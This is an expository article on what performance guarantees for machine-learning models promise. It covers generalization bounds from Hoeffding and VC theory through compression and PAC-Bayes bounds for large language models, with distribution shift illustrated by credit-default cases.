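# Performance guarantees for large learned models, and their reliability when conditions change after deployment

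## What does a performance guarantee promise, and what can change after deployment?

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers don't write the rule that turns an input into an output. They collect examples, run a training procedure that adjusts the parameters until the function's outputs fit those examples, and then apply the function to new cases. Spam filters, credit scores, chatbots and the vision systems of driverless cars work this way. A performance guarantee is a statement about how often, or how badly, such a function can go wrong in use, together with reasons that an outsider can check. Engineers expect such statements about bridges and jet engines, and aviation regulators have begun to ask what the equivalent would be for a learned component.

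Most of the large models now in use are transformers, a design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer splits its input into tokens, such as pieces of words or patches of an image, and represents each one as a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes information from the other tokens into each token's list, in proportions that the layer computes from the tokens themselves. A small network then transforms each list separately. A language model's last step turns the result into a probability for every token that could come next. The design is not biased towards any particular kind of rule, and with enough parameters it can fit almost any pattern, as well as data that has no pattern.

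Researchers have measured how much patternless data a model can memorize. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained transformers on random strings and found that they could store about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with eight billion parameters could store about 3.6 gigabytes of random data. The true capacity may be higher. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, looked for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could reproduce every item in a list of up to 49,920 random facts. The width it needed (the length of each token's list of numbers) grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. They attribute the weaker scaling in earlier work to short training and limited tuning. Their result excludes the table that holds one list per token, which grew with the data,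 so the whole model did not stay as small as the logarithm suggests.

### Risk and the sample

Statisticians score each answer with a loss. For right-or-wrong answers the loss is 0 or 1; for a numerical forecast it might be the squared distance from the truth. A model's risk is its average loss over all the cases it could meet from a given source:

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)]

Here f is the model, x an input, y the right answer, ℓ the loss, and E the average over everything the source could produce. With a 0-or-1 loss, the risk is the true error rate. Nobody can compute the risk directly, because that would require having every case. Developers can compute the empirical risk, which is the average loss on their finite sample. The generalization gap is the risk minus the empirical risk on the training data. The transformers that Basareh and colleagues trained have nearly the widest possible gap, because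 they make no errors on the facts in the training list and do no better than guessing on any other fact of the same random kind.

Inferring the risk from a sample requires an assumption about how the cases are generated. The usual assumption is that they are i.i.d., meaning independent draws from one unchanging source. A weaker assumption is that they are exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability does not depend on their order. Cards from a shuffled deck are exchangeable because every order is equally likely, but they are not independent, because an ace on the first card makes an ace on the second less likely. Loans issued over ten years of changing economic conditions are neither i.i.d. nor exchangeable, because a loan's place in the sequence helps predict its outcome.

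### The four parts of a guarantee

A performance guarantee bounds some quantity at a stated level of confidence, under certain assumptions. Suppose the developers of an office spam filter hold back 10,000 labelled messages, run the finished filter on them once, and find 200 mistakes, an empirical risk of 2%. They can then use Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent draws, to add a margin of √(ln(1/δ)/2n), where n is the number of messages and δ is the chance they accept that the bound is wrong. With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the margin is 1.2 percentage points, so they can state with 95% confidence that the filter's risk is at most 3.2%.

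That is an average-case guarantee. A worst-case guarantee covers every input in some specified set. In Don Monroe's *Neurosymbolic AI* (Communications of the ACM, 2022), the computer scientist Swarat Chaudhuri gives the example of a bank, where money that leaves one account must always appear in another, whether or not the software includes a neural network. Programmers can sometimes prove such a property from the code.

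| Part | Spam filter | Money transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Share of messages it misfiles | Difference between money debited and money credited |
| Bound | At most 3.2% | Zero, for every transfer |
| Confidence | 95%, over the draw of the test sample | Complete, if the proof is sound |
| Assumptions | Test messages and future messages are i.i.d. from one source; nobody tuned the filter on the test messages | The proof's picture of the program and the machine matches the real ones |

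Both guarantees in the table are narrower than they may seem. The 95% concerns the luck of the test sample. Developers who repeated this procedure many times would state a false bound at most one time in twenty. The 95% doesn't apply to any single message. The 3.2% is an average, so errors can be concentrated in one group. If 1% of the office's mail is in Welsh, the filter could misfile all of it and still meet the bound. The transfer guarantee allows no such exceptions, but it covers only the property that someone wrote down, and a program can satisfy it while paying the wrong person. A bound can also be true but useless, such as "at most 100% of messages", and theorists call such bounds vacuous.

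A good test score, such as 98% correct on 10,000 messages, describes only the messages tested, so it is neither kind of guarantee. To turn it into a guarantee about other messages, someone must add the margin, the confidence level and the assumptions, and be prepared to defend the assumptions. If spammers change their wording next month, the theorem behind the 3.2% will still be true, but it will no longer apply to the mail that is arriving.

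### Three ways for the source to change

Distribution shift is any difference between the source of a model's training or test data and the source of the data it receives in use. Suppose a bank uses loans from good years to train a model that predicts default, then keeps using the model in a recession. The input x is an application (income, debts, credit score), and the outcome y is whether the borrower defaults. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) uses p for the old source and q for the new one. The joint distribution of x and y can be split into p(x), the distribution of applications, and p(y|x), the chance of default given an application. It can also be split into p(y), the default rate, and p(x|y), the distribution of applications among borrowers who default and among those who repay.

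Under covariate shift, the mix of applications changes but the chance of default for a given application does not: q(x) ≠ p(x), while q(y|x) = p(y|x). Perhaps more self-employed people apply. A model that had learned the relationship exactly would still predict the right probabilities. Real models are more accurate for some kinds of applicant than for others, so their overall risk depends on the mix. If a model errs on 5% of salaried applicants and 20% of self-employed ones, a move from a 90:10 mix to 50:50 raises its risk from 6.5% to 12.5%, even though the model and each type of borrower are unchanged.

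Under label shift, the default rate changes, but the distribution of applicant profiles among defaulters stays the same, as does the distribution among repayers. In symbols, q(y) ≠ p(y), while q(x|y) = p(x|y). If the default rate doubles from 10% to 20%, then by Bayes' rule, an applicant whose profile is twice as common among defaulters as among repayers goes from an 18% chance of default to a 33% chance. The old model's probabilities are now all too low, but its ranking of applicants from safest to riskiest still holds, and the bank can correct the probabilities once it knows the new default rate.

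Concept shift does the most damage to a fitted rule. The right answer for the same input changes, so that q(y|x) ≠ p(y|x), and in the pure case the mix of inputs stays the same. Reweighting the old data cannot reveal the new relationship, because the old data do not contain it. A shift of this kind began in American mortgages before the recession. Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, fitted a default model to subprime loans from 1997–2000 and applied it to loans from 2001 onwards. It predicted too few defaults, and the shortfall grew as lenders sold more of their loans to investors. They argue that a lender who means to sell a loan has little reason to find out what the investor cannot verify, such as whether the borrower is about to lose their job. Borrowers with the same credit score and the same size of loan relative to the house's value therefore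 became riskier as a group.

Falling house prices do not explain all of the error. The model already fell short on loans from 2001–2004, while prices were rising, and about half of the error remained when Rajan and colleagues refitted the model on a moving window and allowed for price changes. In a check within the early period, on loans from 1999 and 2000, errors averaged about zero. The case also shows that the type of shift depends on which variables the model includes. If the data had included job security, much of this change would have counted as covariate shift.

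Shifts of a single pure type are rare in practice. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) reports criticism that neither covariate shift nor label shift alone is sufficient for common tasks, and analyses shifts that combine the two. In the Brazilian credit data in *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (2022), the inputs drifted from the start of the record. After February 2020, as the pandemic arrived, changes in the outcomes accounted for a larger share of the total shift. Credit scores in the Great Recession are another mixed case. Scores are designed only to rank borrowers, so they could not have forecast a general rise in defaults. But *Predicting Consumer Default* (2019) reports that the ranking also became markedly less accurate in those years, which label shift alone would not have caused. The ranking from the paper's own deep-learning model remained about as accurate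 as before, so the deterioration was not inevitable.

Credit models are also built on old data. Borrowers can take a long time to default, so lenders have to wait for outcomes to train on, and the oldest data behind a model are commonly three years old when it is deployed, according to *Comment: Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Rahman and Tabassum, 2026) gives a rough idea of how further ageing affects performance. In that study, a model trained on pre-2010 loans and left unchanged until 2018 ranked a random defaulter as riskier than a random repayer 61% of the time on average, compared with 66% with yearly retraining and 50% by chance. Some of the difference between the two models may come from retraining on more data rather than newer data, and the comparison rests on one dataset.

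### When nobody checks

A shift matters more in unattended deployment, where a model's output takes effect before any person checks it. If a loan officer reads the model's recommendation before deciding, the bank's error rate depends on both the officer and the model, but if software approves loans without review, the bank's error rate is the model's error rate.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) observes that developers often make a "closed-world assumption" that training, test and run-time data all come from one distribution. The paper says that once a system leaves its operational design domain, the conditions its designers specified, nobody can assume that its safety guarantees hold, and that in a complex environment it is hard to tell when this has happened. Returning control to a person only partly solves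 the problem. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (National Academies, 2025) cites studies in which human monitoring broke down as tasks grew more complex and each supervisor had more robots to watch.

### The complaint, and a reply

Engineers in the industry were worrying about missing guarantees well before chatbots. In *Deep Learning*, Marcus (2018) cites a 2014 essay by D. Sculley and colleagues at Google, who called machine learning "the high-interest credit card of technical debt". Marcus takes this to mean that it is fairly easy to build a system that works in some limited circumstances, but hard to guarantee that it will work in others, where new data may not resemble the training data. He also recalls a 2015 talk in which the researcher Léon Bottou pointed out that aircraft designers build complex systems out of simpler ones with sound guarantees, and that machine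 learning lacks comparable parts.

In a 1997 experiment, the cognitive scientist Marcus trained three-layer networks to copy binary numbers from input to output, using only even numbers. The networks correctly copied some even numbers they had not seen but failed on all the odd ones, answering 14 for 15, for example. Every training number ended in a zero, so nothing in training required the networks to copy the last digit. This is a small example of covariate shift, since the inputs changed but the rule for the right answer did not. These networks were very small and very old, so the result cannot establish how a modern transformer behaves.

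In October 2022, Monroe wrote in Communications of the ACM that deep learning lacks the kind of performance guarantees "customary in computer science". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told him that its well-known weaknesses were specific to models trained for one task with labelled examples, and that many would essentially disappear in models trained generically. LeCun may be right, but he was predicting fewer errors, and a model can make fewer errors without any guaranteed limit on them.

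In *Performance (Not) Guaranteed*, Vincent Carchidi defines a performance guarantee as reliability good enough to deploy a product for its marketed purpose without regular human oversight. He argues that industry has lowered its standard since 2012, and faster since 2022, by shipping models that lack this reliability. His test case is a set of block-stacking puzzles on which Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, scored perfectly and OpenAI's o1-preview, a model from 2024, did not. Carchidi could have made more of this example. Fast Downward merits a guarantee because it searches by the stated rules of the puzzle, not because it scored perfectly. The guarantee therefore extends exactly as far as someone can state the rules, which nobody can do for a task like "write a helpful reply".

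He also gives past software too much credit. In *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?*, Hoare (1996) put the errors in professionally written, delivered programs at between one and ten per thousand lines, and acknowledged that programmers had proved very little of it correct. Yet software errors caused only about ten of the several thousand deaths that one analysis reliably attributed to dependence on computers. Hoare, who had spent much of his career on methods of proof, credited design reviews, severe testing, over-engineering and the steady removal of faults from products already in use. Twenty years later, John D. Cook noted that systems had grown far larger and formal proof was still uncommon. The same defence applies to people, since no one has proved a bound on the error rate of a particular surgeon or loan officer, and hospitals and banks rely instead on examinations, supervision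 and a record of past work.

This is a strong reply to anyone who demands a theorem before any use, but it is weaker where conditions change. Hoare compared software faults to two populations of mosquitoes. Programmers swat the ones that bite at once, and everybody lives with the larger population that hardly ever bites. Living with those remaining faults depends on people continuing to use the program in much the same way, because a new kind of use can trigger faults that no earlier user did. A surgeon's record also comes from past conditions, but people sometimes adapt where a trained model does not. The National Academies describe a drone controller that learned by trial and error and beat the Swiss racing champion by half a second. After a small change to the track, the human champions beat it easily.

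## Why does classical learning theory say so little about a transformer?

The office spam filter's 3.2% bound came from 10,000 messages that its developers kept out of training. Statistical learning theory, which the mathematicians Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis founded around 1970, tries to bound a model's risk from the training data alone. Such a bound would also explain why a model that fits its training examples should do well on others. For a large transformer, the classical bounds are true but vacuous.

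### Paying for the choice of model

Hoeffding's inequality applies to a single model fixed before anyone draws the sample. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, the chance that this model's risk exceeds its empirical risk by t or more is at most e^(−2nt²), where n is the number of examples. This bound does not apply to a trained model, because the training procedure selected it for its low loss on those same examples. Similarly, if a thousand people each guess ten coin tosses, someone will probably get all ten right, but that person's record does not help predict the eleventh toss.

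The remedy is to limit the chance that any model the procedure could have picked has a misleading record. Call the set of those models the class H, and let |H| be the number of models in it. The chance that at least one of several things happens is at most the sum of their separate chances, a fact known as the union bound. So the chance that some model in H exceeds its empirical risk by t or more is at most |H|e^(−2nt²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for t gives a bound that holds, with probability at least 1 − δ, for every model f in H at once:

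R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + √((ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

Here R̂(f) is the empirical risk on the training data. The only new term is ln|H|, which accounts for using the data to choose f from the class H. Its effect is modest when the class is small. A spam filter with 20 yes-or-no settings has about a million possible versions. With 10,000 training messages and δ = 0.05, the bound adds 2.9 percentage points to the empirical risk, compared with 1.2 for a single version fixed in advance. The bound assumes that the examples are i.i.d. and that nobody chose the class after looking at them. It assumes nothing else about their source.

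A transformer with 7 billion 16-bit parameters stores 112 billion bits in them, so the class contains up to 2^(112 billion) models, and ln|H| is about 77.6 billion. Suppose the developers trained it on a million independent documents and scored it on each from 0 to 1, where 1 is total failure. We have to count documents rather than words because the words within a document are not independent. The penalty is √(77.6 billion / 2 million), or about 197, far above the maximum score of 1. Reducing the penalty to 1 would take 39 billion documents, and reducing it to 0.1 would take 3.9 trillion.

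### Finer counts of flexibility

Counting parameter settings is crude because many settings give the same answers. The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, depends only on the answers. It is the largest number d of points that the class can label in all 2^d possible ways. Straight lines in a plane can split three points that are not in a row in all eight ways, but they cannot split any four points in all sixteen, so their VC dimension is 3. With n training examples, the generalization gap is at most of the order of √(d ln n / n). A bound that holds for every source and shrinks as data accumulate exists exactly when d is finite.

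The number of parameters is not always a good guide to d. The curves sin(αx), for example, have one parameter and an infinite VC dimension (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026, *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*). But in neural networks, d grows with the number of weights. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, the 7-billion-parameter transformer could store about 25 billion random bits, which suggests that it could easily memorize an arbitrary yes-or-no label for each of a million documents. If so, d is at least a million and the VC bound is vacuous too.

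Rademacher complexity measures the same flexibility on the actual inputs. Assign each input a label of +1 or −1 by tossing a coin, find the model in the class whose answers agree best with the coins, and average over many rounds of tossing:

Rad(H) = E[ max over f in H of (1/n) Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ]

The σᵢ are the coin tosses. A class that cannot fit noise scores close to 0, and one that can fit any noise scores 1, which makes the bound vacuous. In *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025) note that VC and Rademacher bounds are often vacuous for large language models. They attribute this mainly to the number of parameters and to losses with no upper limit.

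### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) ran a close variant of the coin-tossing test on real networks in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They replaced every training label with a random one in two standard collections of labelled photographs, CIFAR-10 (50,000 training images in ten categories) and ImageNet (about 1.3 million in a thousand). They then trained ordinary image-recognition networks on these images without changing the training settings. The results below are for networks trained without regularizers, the usual methods for discouraging memorization.

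| Images and network | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small Inception (1.6 million parameters) | True | 100% | 85.75% |
| CIFAR-10, small Inception | Random | 100% | 9.78% |
| ImageNet, Inception V3 | True | 99.53% | 59.80% |
| ImageNet, Inception V3 | Random | 95.20% | 0.11% |

The networks fitted random labels almost as easily as the true ones, and training took only a small multiple of the usual time. Test accuracy was no better than guessing, since random labels leave nothing to learn. The networks also fitted images made of random pixels. Regularizers improved test accuracy on the true labels, but the networks could learn without them. The small Inception network reached 89% with regularizers and 86% without.

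A bound that depends only on the model class, the number of examples and the confidence level gives the same number for both CIFAR-10 rows. To be valid, that number must be at least 90 percentage points, the generalization gap of the network trained on random labels, so it is useless for the network trained on true labels, whose gap was 14 points. Bounds based on Rademacher complexity have the same problem, because Rademacher complexity depends on the images but not on their real labels. These bounds can still be correct, and a bound that takes account of the labels, or of the particular model that training produced, could distinguish the two cases.

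These were image networks from a decade ago, but the argument applies to any model that can memorize data with no pattern. Basareh and colleagues trained transformers on random facts, and the transformers memorized them.

### Counting only what training can reach

An obvious way to tighten the bounds is to consider a smaller class of functions. Gradient descent starts from random weights and changes them in small steps that reduce the loss, so training may reach only a small fraction of the functions the network's design allows. Norm-based bounds try to use this by replacing the parameter count with measures of size, such as how strongly each layer can stretch its input and how far the weights have moved from their starting values.

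Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested two of these bounds on five-layer networks that read handwritten digits. The bounds were far too large. With ten times as much training data, the test error fell to a little over a third of its former value, but the bounds became almost five times larger because the weights moved further during training. This happened when the weights were updated after every example, and the problem was less severe with larger batches. Zhang and colleagues had already found that the size of the weights was a poor guide to accuracy. Also on handwritten digits, a change in preprocessing halved the error of a simpler method while the norm of its weights rose from 220 to 390.

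All the bounds so far rest on uniform convergence, which requires that, for nearly every training sample, the gap between training and test error is small for every model in the class at once. Nagarajan and Kolter then asked whether any bound of this kind could work. They proved that even the smallest class worth considering, which contains only the models that the training procedure actually outputs on typical samples, can be too large for uniform convergence to give a useful bound.

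Their simplest example is a linear classifier. Each input has a few numbers that indicate the label and many more that are random noise. Training takes one step, which adds up the training inputs, each multiplied by its label of +1 or −1. On a training example, the informative numbers contribute 4 towards the right answer and the noise contributes about 32, because the weights contain a copy of that example's noise. On a new example, the noise contributes almost nothing, so the informative numbers determine the answer, which is nearly always right. Reversing the sign of the noise in every training example, while keeping the labels, changes the noise's contribution to about −32. The total is then about −28, and the same classifier gets every one of these altered examples wrong.

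The reversed sample is as probable as the original, so any collection of samples that covers nearly all the probability must include some sample together with its reversal. A model trained on that sample has a risk close to 0, but its empirical risk on the reversed sample is 1. A uniform bound must allow for that difference, so it is close to 1 even though the actual gap between the model's risk and its training error is close to 0. Nagarajan and Kolter found the same pattern experimentally in a two-layer network with 100,000 hidden units.

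They limited their claim, as the "may" in their title suggests. The examples are artificial, the proof concerns two-sided bounds (on the gap in either direction), and it leaves open whether uniform convergence works for training with explicit regularization. The result also doesn't contradict the classical theorem that learnability requires uniform convergence. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) explains that the theorem is about success on every possible source, while the counterexample concerns one algorithm on one source.

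Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, accepted the counterexample but sought another way to use uniform convergence. They compare the trained model with a surrogate, a closely related model that fits the training data less well but belongs to a better-behaved class. Uniform convergence bounds the surrogate's gap, and other arguments bound the difference between the two models. In one case, a linear regression with more parameters than examples, the surrogate is the model that training would have produced from labels without noise. Uniform convergence can therefore still be part of an explanation, but the result is much less useful to an engineer, because nobody has the noise-free labels needed to compute that surrogate.

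### No free lunch, and perfect scores without stability

People sometimes cite the "no free lunch" theorems as proof that no general-purpose learner can be reliable. Suppose a spam filter must label three unseen emails. If all eight possible labellings are equally likely whatever the training data showed, any set of predictions gets 1.5 right on average. David Wolpert proved the general result in 1996: averaged over all possible labellings, every learning algorithm is equally accurate on unseen examples. A related theorem shows that for every algorithm there is some data source on which it will probably do badly.

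Both results depend on considering every conceivable source, and nearly all of those sources have no pattern. They show that no one can guarantee low risk without assuming something about the source, even when the data are i.i.d. They do not imply that a transformer must fail on English or on photographs. They also do not conflict with the finite-class bound, which limits the gap between risk and empirical risk but does not guarantee that either is low.

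*The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning* (Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues, 2023) proves that, for a large family of data sources, networks can be constructed that make no errors on the training or test data but change their answer on nearly half of those examples after almost any tiny random change to the input. With 10,000 examples, at least 4,500 are almost certain to be unstable. A stable network of the same design, with the same perfect score, also exists, and its weights can be arbitrarily close to those of the unstable one. Minimizing the loss alone therefore does not favor the stable network.

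This theorem concerns what can exist. Its construction places data directly on the network's decision boundary, and Bastounis and colleagues do not show that ordinary training produces such a network. But the theorem establishes that low risk and stability are separate properties. The source may never produce the altered inputs, so even a valid and tight bound on the risk would not cover them.

### The case that the older theory is enough

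In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) argues that theorists have had the tools to explain generalization for decades but have concentrated on the wrong ones. A polynomial with terms up to the 150th power can fit pure noise perfectly. If training penalizes the high powers more than the low ones, the polynomial remains just as flexible but fits a simple pattern with a simple curve. Wilson thinks large networks generalize for a similar reason, and he reproduces the results on partly random labels with a Gaussian process, a much older type of model.

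The formal version is a small change to the finite-class bound. Before seeing the data, assign each model a weight P(f), with the weights adding up to at most 1. In the union bound, allow each model a failure chance of δP(f) in place of an equal share. The result is:

R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + √((ln(1/P(f)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

Equal weights of 1/|H| recover the original bound. If models with shorter descriptions get larger weights, the penalty depends on the number of bits needed to describe the trained model, however many other models the design could have expressed. Compression bounds and the related PAC-Bayes bounds use this idea, and Wilson cites non-vacuous examples for models with billions of parameters.

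Such a bound can distinguish the two cases in the random-label experiment. Fifty thousand random labels from ten categories contain about 166,000 bits of information, and a network that has memorized them all almost certainly can't be described in fewer bits. Its penalty is therefore at least 1.07, so the bound is vacuous, as it should be. A network trained on true labels may have a much shorter description, and so a much smaller penalty. Wilson adds that larger networks often end up more compressible than smaller ones, which would help to explain why they can generalize better even though the class-based bounds get worse as networks grow.

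Sterkenburg and colleagues object that this account moves the simplicity requirement from the class of models to individual models. The classical theorems hold whether or not the world is simple. In Wilson's argument, whether a model counts as simple depends on the language used to describe it. Bounds like his are tight only if the models that fit the data happen to have short descriptions in the chosen language, which is an assumption about the data.

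That is a good objection to Wilson's explanation, but it is weaker against the guarantee. If someone fixes the language in advance and then finds that the trained model fits well and has a short description in that language, the bound is valid without assuming that the world is simple. If the description is long, the bound is vacuous but still true. It remains unexplained why training on real data so often produces compressible models, and Wilson himself says it is an open question why this tendency is stronger in larger models.

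The model also has to be very compressible. Uncompressed, the 7-billion-parameter transformer takes up 14 gigabytes, and Wilson's formula gives it the same penalty of 197 as before. With a million documents, the penalty drops below 1 only if the model compresses to about 360 kilobytes, roughly 1/39,000 of its original size.

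## Can an error bound be computed for a large language model?

Since 2024, researchers have computed non-vacuous error bounds for language models with up to 70 billion parameters. Nearly all of these bounds depend on describing a model, or a change to a model, in few enough bits. The bounds vary widely in what they cover, and even a low bound can provide a guarantee that few users would want.

### From counting models to counting bits

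The weighted form of the finite-class bound needs weights P(f) that add up to at most 1, and a file format can supply them. Suppose someone fixes a way of writing models as strings of bits, in which no complete string is the beginning of another. The values 2^(−length) then add up to at most 1, by a standard result called Kraft's inequality, so each can serve as a model's weight. If a model compresses to C bits, ln(1/P(f)) is at most C ln 2, plus about 2 ln C to record the length of the file. Substituting this into the weighted bound gives the compression bound:

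R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + Δ √((C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

Δ is the difference between the largest and smallest possible loss, which is 1 for right-or-wrong answers. The term C ln 2 dominates, so a developer needs about 35 examples for every bit of the model to keep the penalty below 10 percentage points.

Developers can train the model however they like, try thousands of settings and compress the result with any tool, because the bound holds for every describable model at once. They only have to fix the decompression program before seeing the data and include in the description anything they chose afterwards. The bound applies to the decompressed model, so if compression rounds the weights, it covers the rounded model rather than the original.

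PAC-Bayes bounds extend the same idea from one model to a probability distribution over models. Let P be a distribution fixed before training, and let Q be the distribution that training produces. Each prediction uses a model drawn at random from Q. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average risk under Q is at most

average empirical risk under Q + Δ √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n)

KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(Q(f)/P(f)) over models f drawn from Q. It is small when training has not moved Q far from P. If Q puts all its probability on a single model, the divergence equals ln(1/P(f)), and the result is almost the same as the compression bound. The link to description length also holds when Q is spread out, because a network that stays accurate when noise is added to its weights can be described without giving those weights to many decimal places.

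In 2001, John Langford and Rich Caruana used this approach to bound the error of a network with two hidden units. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, extended it to networks with millions of parameters, trained on only tens of thousands of examples. They searched for the Q that minimized the bound. Their guarantee applies to the resulting randomized network, not the one ordinary training would have produced.

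### Whole documents as data points

Language models raise two further difficulties. First, the usual loss is −log₂ of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. This loss is 1 bit for a probability of one half and about 10 bits for one in a thousand, but it is infinite for a probability of zero, so Δ has no limit. Second, the tokens within a document depend on each other, so they are not i.i.d.

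In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024) dealt with the dependence between tokens by treating each document as one data point and averaging the loss over its tokens. They capped the loss by mixing a small share α of uniform guessing over the vocabulary into the model's predictions. With α = 0.1 and GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the worst possible loss is about 19 bits per token.

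They then had to make the model compress to a very small size. They froze GPT-2's random starting weights and trained only some of the layers, by adding a product of two thin matrices to each layer's weights (a technique called LoRA, for low-rank adaptation). They also computed the entries of those matrices from a much shorter list of numbers, using a fixed random projection. Only the short list needs to be stored, because a program can regenerate the starting weights and the projection from a random seed. They called this combination SubLoRA. The table gives their results for the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. Random guessing gives a loss of 15.62 bits per token.

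| How the model was compressed | Guaranteed loss, at most (bits per token) | Measured loss on held-out text |
|---|---|---|
| SubLoRA | 12.12 | 10.53 |
| Thin matrices only | 13.09 | 11.21 |
| Random projection only | 14.59 | 13.85 |
| Ordinary training, then rounding and coding | 70.76 | 4.35 |

The model with the best guarantee performs much worse than the one with no useful guarantee. A loss of 4.35 bits means the right token typically gets a probability of about 1 in 20, while the guaranteed 12.12 bits means about 1 in 4,500. The SubLoRA model often wrote ungrammatical text. The upper bound on the error rate of its first guesses was 96.41%, compared with an error rate of 99.99% for random guessing.

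These numbers understate how strongly the result shows that language models do more than memorize. On the same training documents, versions with up to 849 million parameters had slightly lower bounds on the loss than the smallest version, whereas a class-based bound would have grown with model size. When Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the tokens within each training sequence, the bound on first guesses became vacuous, so the original bound had depended on word order.

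### Tokens as data points

A training set has far more tokens than documents. In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) treat each token as a data point without assuming that tokens are independent. For each token, they subtract the loss expected given all the preceding text from the model's actual loss. This difference is zero on average, whatever the preceding text was. A running total of such differences is called a martingale, and Azuma's inequality limits how far it can drift, much as Hoeffding's does for independent draws. The n in the bound can then be the number of tokens.

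With so much more data, far less compression is enough. Lotfi and colleagues took published versions of Meta's LLaMA2 models whose weights other researchers had rounded to about 2 bits each after ordinary training. They computed bounds using Amber, a text collection with 1.2 trillion tokens.

| Model | Guaranteed loss, at most (bits per token) | Wrong first guesses, at most |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 4.28 | 47.50% |
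| LLaMA2-13B | 4.51 | 47.85% |
| LLaMA2-70B | 6.39 | 58.26% |
| Random guessing | 14.97 | 99.99% |

These models write good text, and the bounds required no change to their training. The bounds hold whether or not Meta trained the models on Amber, because the penalty covers the description of every weight. The largest model has the worst bound even though it fits the text best. At 2 bits per weight, its description takes about 140 billion bits, which adds roughly 20 percentage points to its bound on first guesses. The 7-billion-parameter model's description adds about 6 points.

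The token-level bounds apply only to the contexts in the collection. They limit the expected loss if the next token in each context were drawn again, averaged over those contexts. For example, if Amber contains the words "The patient was given a", the bound allows for other ways in which that sentence might have continued, but not for a sentence that begins differently. Almost every prompt that a user types is a new context, which the bound does not cover.

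Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge this restriction but argue that the bounded quantity is still informative. Many contexts, especially at the start of a sentence, allow a wide range of next tokens, so a model can't do well simply by remembering which one occurred. They also estimated the quantity for GPT-2 models of several sizes and found a 97.9% correlation with accuracy on other tasks. This is good evidence that the quantity measures something useful, but it does not extend the guarantee, because a correlation across a few related models is not a bound on any of them.

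The restriction to contexts in the training data matters little for antibody design. Biologists often start from a known sequence and ask a model which amino acid to substitute at a given position, so the contexts they care about can be ones in the training data. A 94-million-parameter model trained on antibody sequences was guaranteed to be wrong on at most 19.4% of its first guesses, compared with 96.6% for random guessing. The bounds are less useful for chatbots. The versions of LLaMA2 that Meta tuned for conversation had looser bounds than the originals, and the bounds apply to predicting the next token of web text, which is not what chatbots are used for.

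### Why a bound can tighten as models grow

The LLaMA2 bounds worsened with size because the dataset stayed the same. In practice, developers usually train larger models on more data. In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) studied models trained with about 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation. They replaced Azuma's inequality with a new one that accounts for how much the loss varies from token to token.

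Let c be the size of the compressed model divided by the number of training tokens, measured in nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). For a vocabulary of V tokens, their bound is:

expected loss ≤ training loss + c ln V + Σ√c + √(2c) + rounding gap

Σ measures the variation in the loss, and √(2c) accounts for mixing in some uniform guessing. The rounding gap is the increase in loss from storing the model's weights in fewer bits. The main penalty in this bound is proportional to c, rather than to √c as in earlier token-level bounds, and c is smaller than √c when c is below 1.

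The example uses a vocabulary of 50,000, 3 bits per parameter and 20 tokens per parameter, which makes c about 1/9. The four added terms are then about 1.2, 0.03, 0.5 and 0.1 nats, so the expected loss exceeds the training loss by at most about 1.8 nats per token. Since the training loss is around 2 nats, the bound on expected loss is a little under 4 nats. This is well below the roughly 11 nats from random guessing, so the bound is not vacuous. It is loose, however, because the gaps that researchers observe when models see each training token about once are close to zero.

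Finzi and colleagues evaluated the bound on Pythia, a family of open models with public training data. Two parts of the bound shrink as the models grow. Their fitted curve for Σ falls from about 0.67 at 100 million parameters to 0.31 at 7 billion, because better models make fewer large errors. Rounding also harms larger models less. The two largest terms, c ln V and √(2c), do not shrink if the bits per parameter and the tokens per parameter stay fixed. Much of the improvement in the guaranteed loss comes from the lower training loss.

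They also give a more ambitious argument that c itself should fall. Suppose a sender transmits the training text to a receiver who has an identical untrained model. The sender encodes each token using the model's current predictions, and both sides then train on that token. By the end, the receiver has the text and an exact copy of the trained model. The number of bits needed to describe the model is roughly the length of the whole message minus the length of the text when encoded with the finished model. This difference is the area between the training loss curve and its final value. For Pythia, this area grew only with about the square root of the number of parameters, while the number of training tokens grew in proportion to the parameters.

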